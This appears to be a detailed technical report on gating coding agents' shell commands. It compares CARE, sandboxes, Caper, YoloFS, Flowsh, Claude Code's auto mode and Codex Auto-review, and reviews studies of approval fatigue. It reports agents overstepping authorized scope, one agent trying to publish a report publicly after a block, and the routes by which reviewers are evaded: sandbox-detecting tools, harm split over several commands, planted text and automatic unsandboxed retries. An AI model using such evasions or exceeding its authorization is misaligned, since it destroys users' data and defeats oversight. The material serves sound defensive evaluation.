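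CARE stopped 167 of the dangerous commands and 3 of the safe ones, for an F1 score of 85.64%. F1 combines the share of dangerous commands that the gate stopped (75.91%) with the share of stopped commands that were dangerous (98.24%), and is low if either is low. The researchers also tested a static-only version, which has no language model and blocks every command that gets a warning.

| Gate | F1 | Miss rate | False blocks | Average time per command |
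|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 85.64% | 24.09% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |
| CARE, static-only | 84.99% | 24.09% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
| Language model judging every command | 73.09% | 32.73% | 11.25% | 45.90 ms |
| Granite Guardian, IBM's safety model | 65.58% | 17.73% | 45.90% | 17.25 ms |
| 22 text patterns | 29.46% | 82.73% | 0.00% | 0.01 ms |

The low rate of false blocks is CARE's main strength. In a separate test with 300 ordinary shell tasks, an agent completed 57.00% with CARE and 57.33% with no gate. But CARE missed almost a quarter of the dangerous commands. Of the 53 misses, 30 were "workspace escape" commands, which reach outside the project.

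The static-only version caught 75.91% of dangerous commands. It caught only 42.27% without the class score, which is based on what a command does, and 52.73% without the path score, which is based on where the command acts. The class score was therefore the most useful single piece of evidence in this test, but the path score also mattered a great deal.

The language model made little difference on the main test. It reviewed 23 commands and approved three, all harmless `rsync` transfers that the static-only version had blocked. On another test, it weakened the gate considerably. The researchers gave an AI agent harmful tasks and ran the 600 commands it produced in an isolated environment. Without a gate, 74.83% of the commands succeeded. The static-only version reduced this to 37.33%, but adding the language model raised it to 52.50% because the model approved some commands that the static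 checks had flagged. The same model had generated the commands, which may have made it less reliable at assessing them. The shop could use the static checks and send the warnings to a developer instead of a language model.

CARE's F1 also fell to 68.91% on commands from GTFOBins and to 66.33% on commands from published software exploits, with false-block rates of 13.04% and 8.13%. These sets are closer to deliberate attacks than to an agent's mistakes, but the drop suggests the main result would not hold for every kind of command.

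Dangerous commands are also much rarer in ordinary work than in the test, where they made up 40% of commands. Liu and colleagues estimate that if 1% of commands were dangerous, then out of every 10,000 commands CARE would stop about 76 dangerous ones, miss 24 and block 90 harmless ones. More than half of the blocked commands would then be harmless, even though CARE would block fewer than 1% of harmless commands.

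### What the score leaves out

CARE assesses one command at a time, without the user's request or the agent's earlier commands. If an agent downloads a file, makes it executable and then runs it, CARE scores the three steps separately. It scores a deletion the same way whether or not the user asked for it. The path score covers only files, so a command on a production database gets the same path score as one on a test database.

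A total of 0.42 does not mean a 42% chance of harm, and higher totals do not reliably indicate more dangerous commands. In another of the published traces, a command that set up a script to run when the shell closed scored 0.18, although the researchers had labelled it dangerous, while the harmless `rsync` command scored 0.345. Both received warnings, and the language model had to tell them apart.

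Unknown programs are a particular problem for a team with its own tools. Suppose the shop's developers have written a program called `shopctl`, and `shopctl orders purge` empties the orders table. `shopctl` is not on CARE's list, so it gets the default class score of 0.35. If nothing else raises the total, the score is 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105, and CARE allows the command.

Lowering the first threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 would catch it, but in the static-only version that change raised false blocks to 23.10% while reducing the miss rate to 3.18%. This is probably because many harmless commands are plain network commands, which have a base score of 0.12, or unknown programs, which have a base score of 0.105. The shop would do better to keep the threshold and write a rule that denies `shopctl orders purge`.

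## Commands whose text does not show what they will do

`make` is a build tool that follows the instructions in a project's Makefile, and `make clean` normally deletes the files left over from earlier builds. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects in which the user asks an agent to remove the old build files and rebuild, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. In one project, `make clean` deletes only the `build` folder, which `make` then recreates. In the other, `make clean` deletes the source code and the Git history.

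A rule that matches the command's text cannot separate the two cases. An allow rule for `make clean` lets both run, a deny rule blocks both, and an ask rule shows the developer the same harmless-looking line each time. The gate needs information about what the Makefile does to decide correctly.

### Why the test family is not read-only

Many everyday commands run code that the command line does not show:

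| Command | Code that it runs | Possible hidden effect |
|---|---|---|
| `python3 setup.py` | The program in `setup.py` | Anything the developer's account can do |
| `cargo build` | Build scripts, including those of outside packages | A package copies the developer's private key |
| `make migrate` | The `migrate` instructions in the Makefile | The script drops database tables |
| `npm test` | The project's test script, its tests and their set-up and clean-up code | The clean-up deletes sample data |

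Tests often have to create data, change it and remove it afterwards, even though they look like a form of inspection. Suppose an online shop's tests empty the orders table before they start, so that each run begins from the same state. If a setting on the developer's machine points the tests at the production database, `npm test` deletes the customers' orders.

The agent can also change the code between test runs. If it edits a test file and then proposes `npm test`, the allow rule still approves the command because its text is the same, even though its effect may have changed. In practice, an allow rule for `npm test` lets the agent run almost any JavaScript it can write into the project.

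*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. In 52 of them, a filter on shell commands failed because it checked the command's text and not its effect. In 31, an approval prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. People chose to publish these reports, so the reports show how the failures happen but not how often.

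### Wide allow rules

Many developers have stopped approving such commands one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written at least one allow rule for shell commands. About 5% of active users allowed every shell command. Another 43% had rules for interpreters, such as `Bash(python:*)`, which covers any command that starts with `python`.

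Anthropic considers rules that allow interpreters essentially equivalent to allowing everything. If a user has one of these rules, a deny rule for `rm` offers little protection, because a Python program can delete files itself. The share of users with interpreter rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Auto mode now suspends any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, and sends the commands that rule covers to the reviewing model instead. The rule stays in the settings file unless the developer deletes it, and it applies again when they switch to another mode.

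Replacing `Bash(python:*)` with a rule for one script helps, but less than it appears to, because the agent may be able to edit a script in the repository before running it.

### What a sandbox enforces

A sandbox enforces its limits regardless of a command's text, so it blocks deletions outside the permitted folders whether they come from `rm`, a Makefile or a test's clean-up code.

By default, Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code lets commands write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer has added. Inside the project, it still blocks changes to certain files, such as Claude Code's own settings, because a command that could edit them could give itself more access. Commands have no direct network connection. Their traffic goes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against an initially empty list of allowed sites.

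OpenAI's sandbox for Codex turns the network off by default and limits writing to the project and temporary folders. It also makes the `.git` folder read-only. In the project with the destructive Makefile, this would preserve the Git history, so the developer could restore any committed source code. Claude Code's sandbox protects only the hooks and configuration in `.git`.

Neither sandbox would stop the deletion of the source code itself. Codex's optional reviewing model would not stop it either, because that model examines only actions that need approval, and a deletion inside the sandbox does not need it.

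### What a sandbox leaves open

Claude Code's sandbox restricts reading much less than writing. By default, a sandboxed command can read almost every file on the computer, including files that contain passwords. If the command can also reach an outside site, it can send those files there. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can make this possible.

The sandbox also covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tool for reading files runs outside it and follows the permission rules. According to the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, the most common mistake is assuming that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

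When a sandboxed command fails, Claude may propose running it again outside the sandbox. Normally the developer or the reviewing model has to approve the retry, but a matching allow rule approves it automatically. If the shop allows `npm test` and the tests fail because of the sandbox, the agent can rerun them with the developer's full access and no prompt.

Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` turns off these retries. The team should also set `failIfUnavailable` to `true`; otherwise, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed when the sandbox cannot start.

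### The upkeep of a sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox is incompatible with Docker, which runs software in isolated containers, and with Watchman, a file-monitoring program that the test runner Jest can use. Most database drivers ignore the sandbox's proxy, so they cannot connect even to an allowed address.

The shop would probably run into this problem in its search module, whose tests need a small database. On Linux, a sandboxed command cannot connect directly to a database already running on the same machine. The developers could exclude the test command from the sandbox, but it would then have no file or network limits. It would be better for the test script to start its own database, since a sandboxed command can reach servers it started itself.

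Sandbox exclusions reintroduce the problem of matching command text. An entry for `docker *` does not cover a Makefile target that calls Docker, so `make` stays in the sandbox and the build fails. An entry for `make *` would fix the build, but it would also let every other target in the Makefile, including `clean`, run outside the sandbox.

Network lists also need maintenance. OpenAI's policy for Codex allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, so someone has to decide which destinations are expected. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox blocked legitimate work or failed to protect the files inside it. They also found that repeated requests to leave the sandbox lead some users to disable it.

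### How Caper checks a command by running it

Wu and colleagues' system, Caper (October 2026), runs each command before deciding whether to accept its effects. The agent works in a container with its own files and no network connection, and each command goes through five steps:

1. **Snapshot.** Caper saves the state of the container.
2. **Traced run.** The command runs while a Linux tool called `strace` records the files it opens, the processes it starts and the connections it attempts. Caper withholds the output from the agent.
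3. **Effects report.** Caper reduces the record to the events that matter: lasting file changes, attempted connections, output and reads of protected files such as password stores. For small text files, the report includes the changed lines. It also lists files that a process read before it produced output or tried to send data.
4. **Decision.** A reviewing model receives the user's request, the conversation, the command and the report. It allows or blocks the command and gives a short reason.
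5. **Commit or rollback.** If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changes and passes the output to the agent, so the command runs only once. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

The report is short enough for a model to read at every step. In tests, its median size was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the full record.

In one recorded case, the agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, which looked like a routine check of the project's packages. The report showed that the script had read `.env`, which often contains passwords, and tried to contact three network addresses. The reviewing model blocked the command.

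In another case, the user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, but the Makefile target also dropped three tables. The report did not list the tables, but it showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the model blocked the command because of this. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script. Claude Code's auto mode had allowed the original command.

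### SABER, YoloFS-Ext and the safe twins

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two benchmarks. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) contains 716 tasks in which an agent receives an ordinary request in a small software project. In 289 tasks, a project file or a tool's output contains malicious instructions. Another 186 have no attacker but offer a risky shortcut, such as resetting a whole database when a smaller change would do. In the other 241, the project contains evidence that the requested action is unsafe, such as a note in its documentation.

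SABER checks the agent's commands and the resulting files against rules, then uses an AI judge to find harm that the rules miss. Hu and colleagues tested 13 models without a gate. The harm rate ranged from 54.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 84.7% for DeepSeek-R1, excluding runs in which the model failed to do the task or refused unnecessarily.

Wu and colleagues used the 682 SABER tasks that need only the shell, with a newer model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent. They also corrected some of the rules, such as one that counted writing a script to a file as running it. Their rates cover all the tasks they judged, so the rates are not directly comparable with Hu and colleagues' results.

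The other benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, extends a set of tasks by Zhong and colleagues. Each of its 102 dangerous tasks asks the agent to do a routine job with a particular tool. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. The harmful code is in a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program.

Each dangerous task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Comparing the two tasks shows whether a gate can detect danger or simply blocks unfamiliar tools. Blocking the twin's command is a false block.

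| Gate | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Caper in Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
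| **Caper** | **6.7%** | **7.8%** | **1.0%** |

TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard are models that classify actions as safe or unsafe. Like CARE and auto mode, they judge text without observing what a command does. None of these five gates could reliably separate dangerous tools from harmless ones. For instance, gpt-oss-safeguard blocked the harmful command in 14.7% of dangerous tasks and the matching command in 15.7% of safe twins. Qwen3Guard blocked nothing on YoloFS-Ext, so it had no false blocks there.

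The fairest comparison is between auto mode and Caper in Claude Code, because both used the same agent and reviewing model. On SABER, observing the effects lowered the harm rate by about a third, from 14.8% to 10.0%. On YoloFS-Ext, the rate fell much further, from 62.7% to just 6.9%. The reviewing model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so these results do not measure auto mode with the model Anthropic supplies.

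Caper's harm rate was lower, but the agent also safely completed fewer SABER tasks, 48.6% with Caper compared with 57.4% with no approval. Caper blocked at least one command in 78.8% of tasks. SABER has no safe twins, so it is unclear how many of those blocks were necessary. The 1.0% false-block rate on YoloFS-Ext is one twin out of 102, all in small projects, and the rate in ordinary development could be quite different.

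### Predicted and observed effects

An alternative that needs fewer resources would be to have a model read the Makefile and predict what the command will do. Wu and colleagues tested this on YoloFS-Ext. The predicting model followed references between files up to three levels deep, and the reviewing model received the prediction instead of the effects report.

| Information given to the reviewing model | Harm | Safe twins blocked |
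|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Observed effects without the changed lines | 13.7% | 2.9% |

Predictions reduced harm about as much as observation did. The two rates, 3.9% and 7.8%, differ by only four tasks. But with predictions, the reviewing model still blocked most of the safe twins, including every one that used a compiled program, which the predicting model could not read. Observation removed nearly all of these false blocks.

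The effects report did not make up for a weaker reviewing model. With a weaker model, the report reduced false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but the harm rate rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

The main reviewing model did best when it was given only the command and the effects report, with harm falling to 1.0% and no false blocks. This may not hold elsewhere, because in YoloFS-Ext the damaged file is never one that the user asked to change. In real work, the same deletion can be right or wrong depending on the request.

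### Caper's overhead and limits

Caper's snapshots and tracing added about 0.5 seconds to each allowed command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one. The reviewing model took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision, about the same as the 3.3 seconds it took without the report. With about ten decisions per SABER task, reviewing added roughly half a minute. The models cost $0.019 per task, compared with $0.006 for the agent alone.

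A rollback restores only the files in the container. It cannot recall an email or undo a change on another server, so Caper disables the network during the run. If the shop's agent tried to delete orders from the production database, the report would show an attempted connection but not which orders the command would have deleted.

The report also describes only one run, and a script might behave differently on another day or machine. Caper would check the script again if the agent reran it, but not if a developer ran it later or the team put it on the live site.

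An attacker who knew about Caper could write a tool that does nothing harmful when it detects the sandbox, or spread the damage over several commands that each look harmless. The attacker could also plant text in a file that reaches the reviewing model through the report. Neither benchmark tests these attacks, so the harm rates could be considerably higher against an attacker who used them.

### YoloFS: reviewing file changes before they become permanent

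Zhong and colleagues take another approach in YoloFS, a file system that keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The agent can read and use the changed versions as it works. After each command, it receives a list of affected files and can return to an earlier snapshot.

Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS lets the user set rules for particular files and folders, and it can pause a command that tries to open one and ask the user first. If a package's build script tries to read the developer's private key, the prompt names the key, whereas an ordinary approval prompt would show only `cargo build`.

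Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 routine tasks with hidden destructive effects. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. It accepted the changes in the other three, although the user could still have rejected them. In one of these three, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment.

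YoloFS also reduced interruptions. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code needed the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and it completed almost all the tasks either way.

In Wu and colleagues' test, the agent used YoloFS to reverse changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks. Of the other 36, 33 ended in harm. But the test counted damage before any user had reviewed the changes, so a careful user could still have prevented some of it. They also reproduced only the part of YoloFS that the agent uses, and their version blocked nothing. This matters on SABER, where some tasks involve leaked passwords. The harm rate there was 21.2% with YoloFS and 19.7% with no approval, a difference within the margin of error.

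### Flowsh: tracking the data a command reads

Flowsh (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, November 2026) tracks where a command's data comes from and where it goes. It labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When a command opens a file or contacts a site, Flowsh adds that source's label to the command. Any file the command changes inherits the combined label, so the restrictions still apply if another command reads the file later.

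Suppose the shop's agent reads a supplier's untrusted web page and a confidential file of customer orders, then runs a script that tries to contact an outside address. Flowsh stops the request before it leaves the machine, because the web page may have influenced the agent and the address is not authorized to receive the customers' data. The agent can then ask for approval to try again. Like YoloFS, Flowsh holds back file changes, but it applies them automatically if they satisfy its policy.

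Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that requested approval for every action it could not guarantee to be safe. The test used an ideal approver that rejected every action an attack had influenced and approved the rest.

| | Permissive sandbox | Flowsh |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals per completed office task | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Office tasks completed | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Approvals per completed shell task | 9.7 | 0.4 |
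| Shell tasks completed | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Time per shell call | 61–78 ms | 412–982 ms |

Before rounding, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals on the office tasks and 22.5 times fewer on the shell tasks. The comparison somewhat overstates Flowsh's practical advantage, since few developers use a gate that requires approval as often as the one it was compared with. Some of the lost tasks needed a server to keep running in the background, but Flowsh ends every process when the command that started it finishes.

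With no approver, Flowsh blocked all 40 prompt-injection attacks in the test, even though the researchers assumed that the attacker fully controlled the model once it had read the planted instructions. In this setup, Flowsh completed 58.8% of the office tasks.

The tested policy mainly defended against attackers. If everything the agent had read was trusted, Flowsh would let it send confidential data to any address the sandbox permitted, so an overeager agent could upload the customers' orders by mistake. A team can choose a stricter policy, but more commands will then need approval. The tested policy also let commands change ordinary files in the project folder, so it would have allowed `make clean` to delete the shop's source code.

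## Who decides when no rule settles the matter

Rules and sandboxes decide many of an agent's commands, but some commands match no rule and need more access than the sandbox allows. The harness can refer these to the developer or to a reviewing model. The developer knows what the task is for but may have stopped reading the approval prompts. A reviewing model applies the same check to the five-hundredth command as to the first, but it has only the information the harness passes to it.

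### Permission modes

Developers choose who decides by setting a permission mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six for Claude Code:

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | Who decides the rest |
|---|---|---|
| `default` (manual mode) | Reading files in the project | The developer |
| `acceptEdits` | Reading, file edits and common file commands such as `mkdir` and `mv` | The developer |
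| `plan` | Reading, and commands that the reviewing model approves | The developer, who approves a plan before the agent edits anything |
| `auto` | Reading, and file edits in the project | The reviewing model |
| `dontAsk` | Reading, and commands the team has approved in advance | Nobody; the harness refuses them |
| `bypassPermissions` | Almost everything | Nobody |

Deny rules apply in all six modes, and explicit ask rules trigger a prompt even in bypass mode. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines, but in August 2026 it reported that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

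Codex controls approval with two settings. According to OpenAI, the approval policy determines whether Codex asks before any command outside a trusted set (`untrusted`), when it needs to leave the sandbox (`on-request`), or not at all (`never`). The other setting determines whether those requests go to the user, which is the default, or to a reviewing model.

### Approval fatigue

People who answer a long series of prompts tend to pay less attention to each one, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%.

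People may still be reading commands even if they approve most of them. If one proposed command in a hundred were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which is better evidence that they are reading, though people turn down plans for many reasons besides danger.

Measuring attention to permission prompts requires a command that any careful reader would refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured.

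The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length. Of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, the testers had caught only six, so an inattentive person would have added little as a second check.

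Anthropic sells the product that won this comparison, and the test favoured it in some ways. The testers were working on someone else's project, so a bad approval had no consequences for them, whereas the shop's developers would lose real orders. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result is an average over many people and doesn't measure what one careful reviewer can do. Anthropic also gave no false-block rate for the study, and a gate that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect who reached the fiftieth prompt, since people who approve without reading get there sooner.

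For these reasons, 13.6% is a poor estimate of how well an engineer would guard a production database. Even so, closing the gap between 13.6% and 89% would take a great deal of extra care. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that auto mode is better than constant prompts but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

### When people expect danger

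People did better in a browser game that asked them to approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays and found that the average player missed one threat in three.

About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and the players knew their task was to find them. In ordinary work, dangerous commands are rare and the developer is thinking about something else. The two groups differ in other ways too, but the results suggest that expecting danger makes a considerable difference.

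In the game, players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as `rm -rf /`, but 35.0% of commands that accessed credentials and other files outside the task. They most often missed `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved even though the log above the prompt showed that this script sent data to an outside address.

Players also blocked many harmless commands. For example, 45% blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which clears old build output. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

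*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 working developers who use coding agents about how often they approved seven types of action without close review. In total, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

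Among developers who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. The shop's most thorough reviewer of payments code may therefore be approving shell commands without close review.

Developers who knew about the risks did not review actions more carefully either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

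These are people's own accounts of their habits, from a sample that does not represent all developers. Approving a familiar command without studying it can also be sensible. Developers who inspected diffs, which show the changed lines of code, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without studying them. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. A prompt that lists the files a command will delete might help in the same way, much like the YoloFS prompts that name the file a command tries to open.

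### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Tools that only read, and commands that match one of the user's narrow allow rules, run at once.
2. File edits inside the project also run at once, except for changes to protected files such as Git's own data and Claude Code's settings.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewing model, including most shell commands, web requests and tasks that the agent hands to another agent.

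The reviewing model checks an action in up to two stages. It first answers yes or no without reasoning, and is told to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model gets the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer is final. Most actions pass the first stage, so few need the slower check.

The harness shows the reviewing model the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups such as file searches. Anthropic excluded the agent's explanations because they could sway the reviewer toward a bad decision, and command output because it could contain instructions planted by an attacker. Including both also made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions in Anthropic's tests. A separate check scans the output for planted instructions and warns the agent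 about them.

This protection can also hide evidence that a command is dangerous. Suppose the shop's agent lists the databases and the output shows that the live site uses `shop_test`. If the agent then proposes to empty `shop_test`, the reviewing model receives a command that appears to target a test database, but not the output showing that the live site uses it.

Anthropic has since supplied some of the missing facts. According to a September 2026 version of *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code runs `git status` before a command that could discard uncommitted work, to check whether there is any, and passes that information to the reviewing model. The reviewing model also blocks a forced deletion such as `rm -rf "$DIR"` if the value of `$DIR` came only from output that the model cannot see. The agent can try again with the full path written out.

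The reviewing model must also decide whether the user authorized the action. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that a general request such as "clean up the repo" does not authorize a risky step such as a force push, but "force-push this branch" does. Users can also set limits in conversation. If the shop's developer writes "don't push until I review", the reviewing model blocks pushes until the developer lifts the limit. The model can lose this instruction if the harness shortens a long conversation, so a lasting limit belongs in a rule.

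### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic's March 2026 figures come from three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | False blocks, real calls | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false blocks, but it also lets through some harmful actions that the first stage had caught.

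The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for an agent that goes too far while trying to help, but it is based on only about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. The reviewing model was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Sonnet 5, and Anthropic has not published results of this test for that model.

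In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), the model treated this as permission for a force push.

As with CARE, most blocks will be false ones if harmful actions are rare. Suppose the shop's agents make 10,000 calls and 10 of them are harmful:

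| | Calls | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | About 8 | About 2 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | About 40 | About 9,950 |

About one block in six would concern a harmful call, even though the false-block rate is just 0.4%. If only one call in 10,000 were harmful, roughly one block in 50 would concern a harmful call. A block is therefore weak evidence that the agent has done something wrong. But a person who performed like Anthropic's testers would stop only one or two of the 10 harmful calls.

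Two later tests focused on attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve auto mode, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Auto mode also caught about half of the previously missed attacks in a set Anthropic had never seen, which suggests the improvement was not limited to known examples.

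In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weaker evidence for the reviewing model than it seems, because the agents resisted nearly all attacks even with auto mode off, when the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and described an attack that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. In this attack, a software package's instructions tell the agent to use a second package, which steals data, to download files before running the tests.

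### Auto-review in Codex

Auto-review, the reviewing model in Codex, judges requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* emphasises that turning the feature on only changes who answers the agent's requests and gives the agent no new permissions.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

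- 9,280 ran inside the sandbox.
- 720 went to the reviewing model, which approved 713 and refused seven.
- After four of the refusals, the agent continued in a safer way; after the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

In manual mode, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. The 99% approval rate is even higher than the rate among Claude Code's human users, so approval rates alone cannot show whether a reviewer is careful.

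OpenAI tested auto-review on artificial cases, and it refused 90.3% of the overeager actions and 99.3% of the prompt-injection attacks that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The 90.3% is not directly comparable with the 83% that auto mode caught in Anthropic's sample, because Anthropic used real actions.

The two reviewing models also work from different information:

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
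|---|---|---|
| Actions it reviews | Most shell commands and network requests | Requests that need approval, mainly to leave the sandbox |
| Command output | Hidden, apart from selected facts | Visible, in shortened form |
| The agent's explanations | Hidden | Progress messages visible, private reasoning hidden |
| Own checks | None; the harness supplies facts such as Git's status | Can run read-only checks, but rarely does |

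Codex's reviewer could learn from command output that the live site uses `shop_test`, but an attacker can also plant text in that output. OpenAI's testers could sometimes mislead Auto-review into approving a command, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee of security. They add that a model hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check commands.

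### Requests that leave the limits unstated

A reviewing model can only enforce limits it has information about. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 with deliberately ambiguous requests. For example, an agent might be asked to cancel "stale" jobs on a shared cluster where similar jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode let through most of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. Some of these never reached the reviewing model, because the agent made the change by editing a file in the project.

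Ji and colleagues chose cases close to the boundary of what the user had authorized, and they caution against comparing their rates with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic has since added checks on shared clusters, resources the agent did not create and several other risks, but the gap for file edits remains.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks in November with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions their agents proposed.

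The researchers then looked for the reason. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier command output. They added one sentence to each request to state the limits, such as that the agent may delete only files in the development environment that belong to a certain person and component. The reviewers then judged the same actions again:

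| Reviewer | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The added sentence reduced both kinds of error, whereas most changes to a gate reduce one and increase the other. A stronger reviewing model did not reduce both. With one, Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more actions. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model returned no verdict in the second stage, which the harness treats as a block. False blocks on a separate set of 224 authorized actions rose from 23 to 134.

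Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the three agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. However, the researchers took the sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so the limits were complete and correct, whereas a hurried developer will often leave something out.

Even so, the shop can start giving more specific instructions immediately. "Delete only local branches that I created and have already merged" gives both the agent and the reviewing model conditions to check, whereas "Delete my old branches" leaves the agent to guess which branches count.

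Some errors remained because the reviewer gave too much weight to how small or reversible an action was. In one run with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions low for authorization and medium for risk, and approved 16 of them. If the shop wants a limit to hold however small the damage, a deny rule is safer.

### What happens after a refusal

When auto mode blocks an action, the harness tells the agent to look for a safer way to do the task rather than work around the block. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this, and the user decided what to do next.

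The original design also gave the agent the reviewing model's reason. Since version 2.1.208, most sessions return only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", so the agent has to work out what was wrong. The developer can find the action in a list of recent denials and retry it with manual approval.

The session continues after a false block, so the agent usually needs at most one more attempt. But an agent that keeps trying might eventually find a harmful version that passes, so Claude Code goes back to asking the developer after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. An allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the session total.

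Anthropic's original design ended a run if it reached the limit on repeated blocks and no person was present to answer. By September 2026, the agent instead kept working without running the blocked action, so a team that leaves agents running overnight can't rely on repeated blocks to stop them.

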